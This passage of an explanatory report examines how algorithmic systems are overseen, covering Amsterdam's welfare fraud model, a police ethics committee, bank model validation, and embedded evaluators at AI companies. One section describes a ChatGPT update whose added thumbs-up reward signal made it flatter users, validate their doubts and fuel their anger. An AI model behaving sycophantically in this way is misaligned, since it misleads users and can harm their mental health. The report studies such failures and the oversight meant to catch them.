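The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives (people wrongly flagged), and the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports describes a failure in which the number of investigations went up, the share that found a problem barely changed, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch nationals also fared worse than other applicants, the reverse of the first test's result.

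The two accounts of the model's performance in the pilot can't both be right. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 100 people, 60 of them wrongly. If the model flags 130 and is wrong just as often, it flags 78 wrongly, so false positives rise. The city's summary probably draws on the earlier tests, in which the model looked better. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight because it obtained results broken down by group and published its data and code, although it relied on the city to run the tests on real applicants.

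There was also no clean comparison between the model and caseworkers. The joint investigation says a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. The register suggests that staff checked the applications the model had flagged, which may explain the discrepancy. Those checks would have revealed false alarms, but not whom the caseworkers would have picked themselves.

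The developers had trained the model on a group in which more than half the cases deserved investigation, so 0.56 was probably too low a threshold for ordinary applicants, which seems to explain the extra investigations. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number flagged but wouldn't necessarily have removed the new bias.

The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because the pilot could show a worrying difference and still be inconclusive. In an invented example where the model wrongly flags 72 of 800 men and 88 of 800 women, the rate for women is 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

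### The decision to end it

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. Two parties on the city council, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session about the results, and on 17 April 2024 the council agreed with the alderman.

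Groot Wassink's official reason was that the city couldn't rule out discrimination. He later added that other parties would rightly have criticised him for an algorithm with "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also says political pressure was mounting. It's impossible to say how much de Zwart, the results and the politics each influenced the decision, but the Participation Council had given much the same advice in 2022 and the project had continued.

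The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. De Koning and some colleagues wanted about one more year to improve the model. Instead the city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times.

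De Zwart suggested changing the objective to finding people who are entitled to assistance but haven't applied. That system would also need personal data and could make mistakes, but they would be much less likely to lead to someone being investigated.

The city discontinued the Participation Council as of 2024, so benefit recipients lost the body through which they had objected. Openresearch.amsterdam doesn't connect the closure with Smart Check.

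### The West Midlands Police ethics committee

In 2019 West Midlands Police in England gained an ethics committee to advise on projects from its Data Analytics Lab. The Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) call for two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant and four local residents. The committee also has places for campaigners, the police and the commissioner's office. The commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, appoints the chair.

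Members work by consensus, and any member can have their dissent minuted. They can recommend approving a project, changing it or rejecting it. The chief constable need not follow their advice but should ordinarily give reasons for departing from it, which gives the committee something close to a power to demand a reply. The committee's papers are public unless they contain something confidential.

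The committee most clearly rejected a national project called Most Serious Violence, which tried to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. At best, it was right about 38% of the people it flagged, according to *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022). The committee also worried about what officers might do to people on the list, and advised against going ahead. The project ended partly because of this advice. The code turned out to contain an error, and the model was even less accurate than its developers had thought.

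Technical teams sometimes catch a bad proxy themselves. The Lab had hoped to use reports of community tension to predict violence, but it found no satisfactory link between them and dropped the project. The committee praised the decision, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020).

Another model predicts which known offenders will move on to more harmful crimes within two years. After the committee raised concerns, the Lab removed records of stop-and-searches in which officers found nothing. Such records may reflect whom officers choose to stop more than who commits crimes.

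The committee also advised using data only on people the police had charged, not on suspects. In 2022, the force's own evaluation recommended adding suspects, and the two sides were still discussing this in mid-2024 (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*). A committee that can only advise may have to defend the same recommendation repeatedly.

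The committee can also miss problems that are plainly within its remit. When the Lab evaluated the reoffending model in 2022, only 38% of its flags were correct, the same figure that had helped to end Most Serious Violence. Oswald and colleagues found no comment on this drop in the committee's minutes, even though the committee had two places for data scientists.

#### How much influence the committee has

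Oswald chairs the committee and led the 2024 study, so she has an interest in the committee's success, but she is frank about its limits. The committee reviews only what the force brings to it and can't audit whether anyone follows its advice. Many of the projects are based on the idea of identifying people as risks before they do anything. That idea largely determines the projects' objectives, and the committee has neither the remit nor the resources to challenge it.

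Some people in the force think the committee is too powerful. One of the 26 people interviewed for the study complained that finished tools were sitting unused while staff waited for permission, although the decision belonged to the chief constable. The committee can apparently delay a project because staff are reluctant to proceed without its approval, but this isn't a veto, since the chief constable could end the wait at any time.

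Publicity probably helps. Publishing the proposals brought the force repeated national press attention, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The emergence of predictive policing*. But Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically shows whether the force followed the committee's advice on each project, so outsiders can see the advice more easily than the force's response to it.

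The committee also depends on support from the people it advises. Its terms provide for a senior police representative, but the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024) show the chair asking whether one would attend future meetings. Three months later, the newly re-elected commissioner wanted to make the committee a core function of his office, according to his *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024), but a successor could take a different view.

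More recently, the committee, now called a panel, asked the Lab to develop a stalking algorithm further and bring it back. It also persuaded the force to tell callers to the non-emergency line when they are talking to a chatbot. The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* adds that the commissioner's chief executive and head of policy joined the panel that year. Their presence may make the panel's advice harder to ignore but also makes it less independent.

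### GeoMatch and the warnings nobody saw

In the Netherlands, the Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) decides where people live once they have permission to stay. It has been testing GeoMatch, an algorithm meant to place refugees where they are most likely to find work. But according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, GeoMatch finds the refugee who best fits each place, which is a different objective from finding the best place for each refugee.

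An invented example shows the difference. Two refugees need homes, and there is one place in a city and one in a town.

| | Chance of finding work in the city | Chance of finding work in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee A | 70% | 40% |
| Refugee B | 30% | 20% |

Both would do better in the city. If A goes there, they can expect an average of 0.9 jobs between them, against 0.7 if B goes, so a system that maximises employment sends A. Compared with tossing a coin, this raises A's chance of a job from 55% to 70% and lowers B's from 25% to 20%. If GeoMatch's predictions are right, total employment goes up, so it doesn't follow that "everyone loses" under it, as the researchers say. Their stronger point is that the people with the worst prospects get the worst places.

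The predictions are open to challenge too. The researchers found that ethnicity and nationality affected the predictions, while education and work experience had little effect, and that within a family the algorithm focused on whoever seemed most likely to find work, usually the man. Independent assessors had warned COA that some inputs "unmistakably relate to the ethnicity of those involved" and created a high risk of discrimination. Their reports were confidential, and the pilot went ahead. Refugees weren't told why they had been sent to a particular municipality, and COA's staff couldn't see how the system reached its results either. Despite the criticism, COA planned to use GeoMatch on a large scale.

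### What makes authorities stop

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues studied why governments had cancelled automated systems. The pressures included officials' own doubts about whether a system worked, critical press coverage, public protest and legal action. Similar pressures appear in the Dutch and English cases:

| System | Who raised the problem | What happened |
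|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Participation Council, de Zwart, the city's own tests | The alderman stopped it after a poor pilot |
| Rotterdam's welfare fraud score | Journalists | The city dropped it after their investigation |
| Most Serious Violence | Ethics committee | The project ended, partly on its advice |
| Community tension model | The Lab that was developing it | The Lab dropped it |
| GeoMatch | Independent assessors, then researchers and journalists | COA planned to expand it |

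Studying only cancelled systems would leave out cases like GeoMatch and make these pressures look more reliable than they are. The comparison also suggests that poor results can give officials a reason to cancel a system when an objection to its purpose alone does not. An accurate system with a bad objective might therefore be harder to cancel than an inaccurate one.

Relying on journalists to find these problems is slow. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have identified the biases in its score before launch by examining the categories it used and their history in Dutch welfare policy. This kind of review needs someone who knows how the authority has treated people, as well as someone who can test a model.

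### Should the public choose the objective?

The democratic argument for giving affected people and elected officials more than an advisory role starts from the claim that choosing an objective is partly a choice of values. Data can show how many people a fraud model will wrongly flag, but not how many a city should accept to save a given amount of money. When a public authority makes that choice, it uses power over people who often can't go elsewhere. So the choice should belong to officials whom voters can remove, and the people who bear the consequences should have a real say in it.

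Smart Check's fairness test shows how a value choice can look like a technical one. An early version of the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others, so by that measure the bias seems to run the other way. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a good reason, but statisticians have no special authority to choose between the measures on such grounds.

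Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, similarly thought after the pilot that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions that "you cannot put into a checkbox", such as whether profiling is justified. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud than to optimise its detection. That is a welfare policy decision the city would not reach through any fairness test.

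#### What people need to understand

One objection is that laypeople can't foresee the effects of their choices. Amsterdam's council was right that age could be a discriminatory input, but leaving out sensitive inputs didn't prevent bias by nationality. The police committee had much more expertise and still had trouble following the changes in the reoffending model. Voting on individual inputs would probably be a poor use of a citizen panel.

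People don't need to understand a model's weights to choose between outcomes. A technical reviewer could tell them that one version flags 70 in every 1,000 people for investigation, 40 of them wrongly, while another flags 40 and misses more incorrect claims. But somebody has to choose which options to show them. If every option is a fraud model, nobody gets to ask for a system that finds people who are missing out on benefits.

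#### Who speaks for those affected

Fifteen people can't fully represent the roughly 35,000 Amsterdammers who were receiving assistance by the end of 2024. Some members were experienced advocates, who may see more harm than a typical recipient does or may know more about it. In policing, affected people want different things. A young man whom officers keep stopping and a woman whose former partner is stalking her both have a stake in a risk score, but she may want the police to predict more.

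Oswald and colleagues found that the police committee still lacked some community voices, even with places reserved for residents. Rotating members and paying them would probably help, but no selection method can make a small group agree on behalf of everyone. This limit is a stronger reason to be cautious about giving such a panel a permanent veto than to ignore its objection, since the city's data scientists didn't represent benefit recipients either.

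#### What elected officials are rewarded for

Elections give officials authority to choose between values, but they also reward avoiding blame. Groot Wassink could expect criticism for a biased algorithm, while bias among caseworkers had attracted less attention. The city went back to using caseworkers without fixing their bias. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. One answer is that a model can repeat the same mistake across a whole city, but that doesn't justify ignoring bias among caseworkers.

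Voters may also tolerate harm to a minority. The Dutch national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It resigned over the scandal in 2021, long after many of those families had fallen into debt. Elected politicians were also in charge of Australia's robo-debt scheme. People harmed in this way need protections that don't depend on winning a majority, which is one reason they go to court.

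Elected officials can't exercise even the power they have if they hear about a system too late. Developers had been working on Smart Check since 2019, but IJmker and her colleagues learned of it in March 2023, the month the city had planned to begin its pilot. She felt the city was informing them rather than asking them. The council could have debated in 2019, without a model, whether to look for people who claim too much or people who claim too little.

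## Banks and AI companies: validators, expert testers and advisory boards

Amsterdam's benefit recipients could advise the city but couldn't require it to follow their advice. Since 2011, by contrast, US regulators have expected banks to have their models criticised by people who didn't build them and who have enough standing to get them changed. AI companies have mostly set their own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, that some of its expert testers had doubts about, and began withdrawing it three days later.

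### Effective challenge

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the banking rule in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. Its main principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed.

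Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. People have a better incentive to criticise a model if they didn't build it, don't use it and gain nothing when it passes. They need the technical skill to understand it and a good knowledge of the business that uses it. They also need influence, which can come from formal authority, seniority or support from senior management. A competent statistician who finds a serious fault may have very little influence if they report to the manager who built the model.

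The regulators suggested a practical sign of influence, which is a record of cases where a review led the bank to change a model or how it used one. This would be a good test for any oversight body. Amsterdam's Participation Council could cite the inputs that the city removed from Smart Check, but no change in the model's aim.

### What validators can block

The reviewers, called validators, are mostly technical, though the guidance also expects them to know the line of business well. If they find significant faults before a model's first use, the bank should withhold the model or tightly limit its use until the faults are fixed. If the faults are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. It should also review every model at least once a year after launch.

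Under the guidance, validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings to more senior people. The staff who control model risk should be able to restrict a model's use. This comes close to a veto, but the guidance doesn't make a validator's opinion final. The same staff can also let a model run temporarily before validation is complete, subject to controls such as a deadline for finishing it.

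Under the banking rule, banks should also track how often staff override a model. If staff do so frequently, or if their overrides consistently improve results, the model probably needs revising. By contrast, several of Allegheny County's child protection workers felt pressure not to override their tool.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The bank should require the vendor to explain the model's design and intended use, provide test results and state where using the model may cause problems. A hospital that had required this before adopting Epic's sepsis model might have learned much earlier that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders.

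### Do validators question the purpose?

SR 11-7 defines validation as checking that a model performs in line with its "design objectives and business uses". A validator who judges a model by its design objective can pass one that predicts the wrong thing. Back-testing, which compares past forecasts with what happened, has the same weakness, because it covers the period the model was built to forecast.

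Other parts of the guidance invite broader questions. The regulators wrote that developers should begin with a clear statement of purpose, justify any proxies and compare their approach with alternatives. They also warned that an accurate model can be risky if a bank uses it for something it wasn't designed to do.

Suppose a bank trains a mortgage model to predict missed payments in the first year. Back-testing over a year shows that it works well. But a validator who knows mortgages might point out that many borrowers get into trouble in year three, when a low introductory rate ends. The validator would then be challenging the model's objective, and the guidance gives good grounds for doing so.

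The validator's authority is much less useful if the objective suits the bank and harms its customers. Suppose the bank ranks credit card customers by how much they are likely to pay in late fees, and sends its best offers to those at the top. The model may be accurate and profitable. Effective challenge under SR 11-7 mainly protects the bank from financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to its reputation caused by its own models, so a validator would have little reason to object unless the practice looked likely to cause a scandal or break a law.

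The guidance shows what validators may ask, but banks normally keep validation reports private, so outsiders can't easily count how many concern a model's purpose and how many concern its statistics.

### The weaker guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

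The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge. Critics of a model should still have expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But many of the specific expectations have gone:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults | Keep the model out of use or limit it tightly, and reject it if nobody can fix it | Consider whether to correct the model |
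| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Frequent overrides | Often a sign that the model needs revising | No mention |
| Proxies in the data | Identify, justify and document them | No mention |
| Use before validation | Possible, with compensating controls | Possible, for example for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |

The regulators also say they won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. This lets banks match their effort to the risk, which makes sense for a simple model that affects very little. It also gives a validator less support against a manager who wants to launch a model.

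In 2011 the regulators welcomed questions from people who use models in their work, but warned that these users were less likely to challenge a result that benefited them. The new version describes users' input as helpful and drops the warning.

The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks. For example, it covers a model that scores loan applications, but not a generative chatbot that talks to applicants. The regulators consider generative and agentic AI too new and fast-changing to include, and leave banks to decide how to govern them.

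### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how a company gave an AI system the wrong objective. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users, which included flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect people's mental health. According to its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

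#### The added reward signal

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In simplified form, a response's total reward is

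*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ,

where each *r* is the rating from one signal and each *w* is the weight that OpenAI gives it. The signals and their weights together make up the objective.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

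An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model can either point out the flaws or praise the plan:

| Response | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 60% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

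With a small weight on thumbs ratings, training favours the honest response. Once the weight passes 50%, it favours praise, even though each signal's scores for the two responses stay the same. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and its explanation was provisional. It had made several changes that looked good individually, and it thought each might have contributed to the flattery. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse.

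#### Good numbers and uneasy testers

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

The A/B test was partly circular, because OpenAI judges these tests by measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would tend to do well. Reviewers made much the same mistake when they judged the care management algorithm by how well it predicted cost.

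OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the new version in sessions it informally called "vibe checks". Some testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no test in the launch process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered attempts to misuse the model.

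OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as OpenAI wanted. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act much faster than the NHS liver doctors because it owned the whole system and had the old version ready.

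#### Weighing the testers' warning

The episode supports the idea that people who know a system well can notice a wrong objective that doesn't show up in the numbers. The testers, though, were designers who had absorbed OpenAI's principles for how its models should behave, not domain experts in the usual sense. A psychologist might have recognised the danger of validating someone's anger or doubts, but possibly only people who had talked to many earlier versions would have sensed a difference.

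It is harder to say how much weight OpenAI should have given the testers' unease, because it described only the occasion when they turned out to be right. OpenAI had released five major updates to this model in about a year. It would have learned very little from their warning if they had felt vaguely uneasy about all five, but it should have stopped the release if they had felt that way only once. A company could find out how much weight to give such doubts by recording them before each launch and checking later which ones proved correct.

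OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was people's impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, to let some volunteers try certain versions early and to announce even small updates.

These changes considerably alter what counts as a reason to stop. But OpenAI didn't specify whose doubts would be enough, and it didn't give the testers a veto. The same managers could presumably hear the same concerns and launch again, although they would now have to explain why they had set aside their own rule.

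### OpenAI's well-being council

In October 2025 OpenAI brought in people with the expertise that its testers had lacked. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists six members. Most are psychologists or researchers who study how technology affects mental health or children's development, and one is a health philanthropist who began his career as a pediatrician. (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives the number as eight.)

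The council advises OpenAI. It can ask questions and help define healthy use of AI, but OpenAI said from the start that it remained responsible for its own decisions. Individual members did useful work on parental controls, a product OpenAI had already chosen to build. Before and during the rollout, they helped decide which controls to build first and how to word the alerts parents receive if a teenager seems to be in distress.

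The council soon objected to the purpose of another product. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. His staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Gadget Review's *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* reports that the council unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. Its members thought that users might become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access the erotica. One member, citing cases in which people had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

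OpenAI kept working on the feature. At one point its age-checking system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, so the same error rate across all of them would have let in about 12 million.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch but insisted that the feature was still coming. Later that month, after employees and investors had also objected, it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also closed its video app, Sora, that week and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, so it may have been cutting back for other reasons.

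The council probably had some effect, since its warning gave other critics a strong argument. But OpenAI kept going for about two months after every member opposed the plan, which suggests that their advice alone wasn't enough. Technical staff could measure how often the age check failed, but the failure rate didn't show whether a sexual relationship with a chatbot might harm an adult. The psychologists had more to say about that, though nobody yet has good long-term evidence, and OpenAI now wants to wait for long-term research.

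### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an older and more varied advisory body. Its AI ethics board included academics, people with police experience and civil liberties advocates. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it at that time.

In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of a drone that could fire a Taser. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader use than the trial the board had rejected. Axon paused the project within days, after heavy criticism, but nine board members still resigned.

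Even a drone that hit its target every time wouldn't have settled the dispute over whether armed drones belong in schools. Smith could argue that children might die because of a delay, while the majority of the board worried about what police and schools would do with such a weapon once they had it.

Resigning is one of the few powers that members of an advisory body always have. It attracts publicity and makes it harder for a company to claim their support. But each member can resign only once, and afterwards the company has fewer critics advising it. The board's majority would have had much more power if Axon had needed its approval before announcing the drone.

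OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with the final say on the release of new models, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads it. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, joined in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. At least one member is therefore openly critical, but his stated concern is catastrophic risk, and such a committee might not consider a chatbot that flatters people serious enough to stop.

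### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called on leading AI companies to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Assessing training matters here because an evaluator who sees only a finished model may never learn which reward signals shaped it.

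Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions.

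OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest. Altman had earlier pledged "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

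| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Employee-like access, including internal tools | What they need for an agreed scope of work |
| What they may publish | Their findings, with redactions that Anthropic requires | Their findings, with confidential material removed and possible delays |
| Power to stop a launch | None announced | None announced |

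The principles OpenAI published in September mean it can delay assessors from making a problem public while it fixes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable when early publication could do harm, for example if an assessor found a way to make a model help with a cyberattack. A delay would be harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI had chosen a bad objective, because attackers couldn't do much with that information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that it hadn't kept Altman's promise.

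METR published its first results under the new access in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic couldn't prevent METR from publishing this disagreement, even though the subject was sensitive.

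Readers can't fully check who is right, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR did have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This right is important because without it the public might mistake a report with large gaps for a complete one.

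### Independence and its costs

The main argument for independent reviewers is that people who profit from a system, even honest ones, have a reason to overlook its faults. SR 11-7 notes that users may think a model is safe because its results look good for the bank. OpenAI's managers were reassured by an update that users seemed to like, and they could expect erotica to bring in more users and revenue. Someone with no stake in either product might have found it easier to take the risks seriously.

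Outside reviewers can also be biased, toward caution, if they are blamed for harm but not for delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching a good update now rather than later brings 1 unit of benefit, and launching a bad one does 5 units of harm. Launching is worthwhile for society if the chance of harm is below 1 in 6, or about 17%. A company that gets the whole benefit but suffers only a fifth of the harm will launch at any chance below 50%. A reviewer who feels responsible for all the harm but only a fifth of the lost benefit will refuse at any chance above about 4%. Giving this reviewer a veto would stop the company from launching updates that are too risky, but it would also block updates with a chance of harm between about 4% and 17%, which are worth launching.

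This is a good argument against giving outsiders an unlimited veto, but it also applies to a company that decides alone. Deadlines can reduce the problem on both sides. For example, a reviewer could have two weeks to justify a pause, after which someone accountable for both harm and delay would have to decide. SR 11-7 applied a similar idea to use rather than review, suggesting time limits for models that banks use before validation is complete.

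Outsiders may also lack context. In 2011, the bank regulators told banks to weigh the benefits of outside reviewers against the time those reviewers need to learn a bank's data and systems. They also wanted someone inside the bank who could understand the results and make sure that the bank dealt with them. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. The people who sensed a problem with the April update were insiders who knew the model well.

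But the company causes part of this ignorance. Outsiders who can talk to staff, use internal tools and stay for months can learn a great deal, and a company that restricts what they see shouldn't dismiss their objections as uninformed. However, more access may also make outsiders reluctant to criticise the staff they work alongside.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that this had already happened. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubted that these evaluators would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. The essay appeared a month before METR's staff moved in, and METR later disagreed over the warning threshold, which suggests that its ties haven't silenced it.

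Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, who have legal powers. Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement, although doing so after a critical report would look very bad. METR's protection therefore depends on how much Anthropic cares about its reputation, and it may care less when a launch is worth the most money.

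## Challenges from staff, patients, courts and regulators

An organisation can't dismiss a court or a regulator the way Anthropic could end METR's access. People with no committee seat can complain to managers, bargain through a union, appeal, sue or ask a regulator to step in. Some of these routes can force an organisation to act, but most lead only to a new decision about one person. In Arkansas, a lawsuit did end the use of a formula that set disabled people's hours of home care. But the judge ruled against the state because it had given too little public notice, not because the formula was bad, and the replacement caused new harm.

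### Nurses and the scheduling tool

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the US, schedules many of its nurses with Timpani, a tool it developed with the data company Palantir. It has introduced Timpani at roughly 130 of its 190 locations since 2023. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, requested 50 specific shifts over four months, and the software gave her different ones more than half the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises a Wired investigation. She and nurses at other sites said that shifts often had too few nurses or too few experienced ones. On some recent shifts all four of Retzloff's colleagues were junior, and she said she had delayed care for the sickest patients to guide them. Other nurses reported working six shifts in a row, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’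 a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026).

The complaint about experience may concern the tool's objective. Suppose a scheduler is designed to put enough nurses on every shift at the lowest cost. It counts five new graduates the same as five veterans, so a schedule that fully meets its objective can leave a ward with nobody who has handled a crisis. Nurses can appeal a schedule or trade shifts, and they say they now spend more time doing both. These are case overrides, which don't change how the tool counts nurses in the next schedule.

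It isn't clear who can override the scheduler. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes a nurse who spends a week looking for someone with that power and finds nobody. The nurse is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so the scene doesn't prove that nobody at HCA can do it. HCA says that nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions. Both accounts could be accurate if a manager has the power but the night staff don't know that or can't reach the manager. Wired also spoke to only a few nurses, and Retzloff is a leader of National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against such tools.

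Even when staff know they can object, they may need someone senior to back them up. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts how a computer flagged an elderly woman for sepsis while Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department. The usual response includes giving fluids quickly, which can be dangerous for dialysis patients like her. Hart objected, and a physician intervened and changed the treatment. The decision was good, but it overrode the system only for this patient.

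Nurses at Kaiser Permanente's call centres have challenged an objective more directly, saying that the company's AI and monitoring tools put speed and savings above quality and safety (The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026)). A nurse who keeps a caller on the line for ten extra minutes may notice a symptom the caller hadn't thought to mention, but those minutes would lower the nurse's calls per hour. Kaiser also runs the ward alerts that preceded a fall in deaths, so the dispute over these particular tools doesn't show that it uses AI badly in general.

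### What an employer must do

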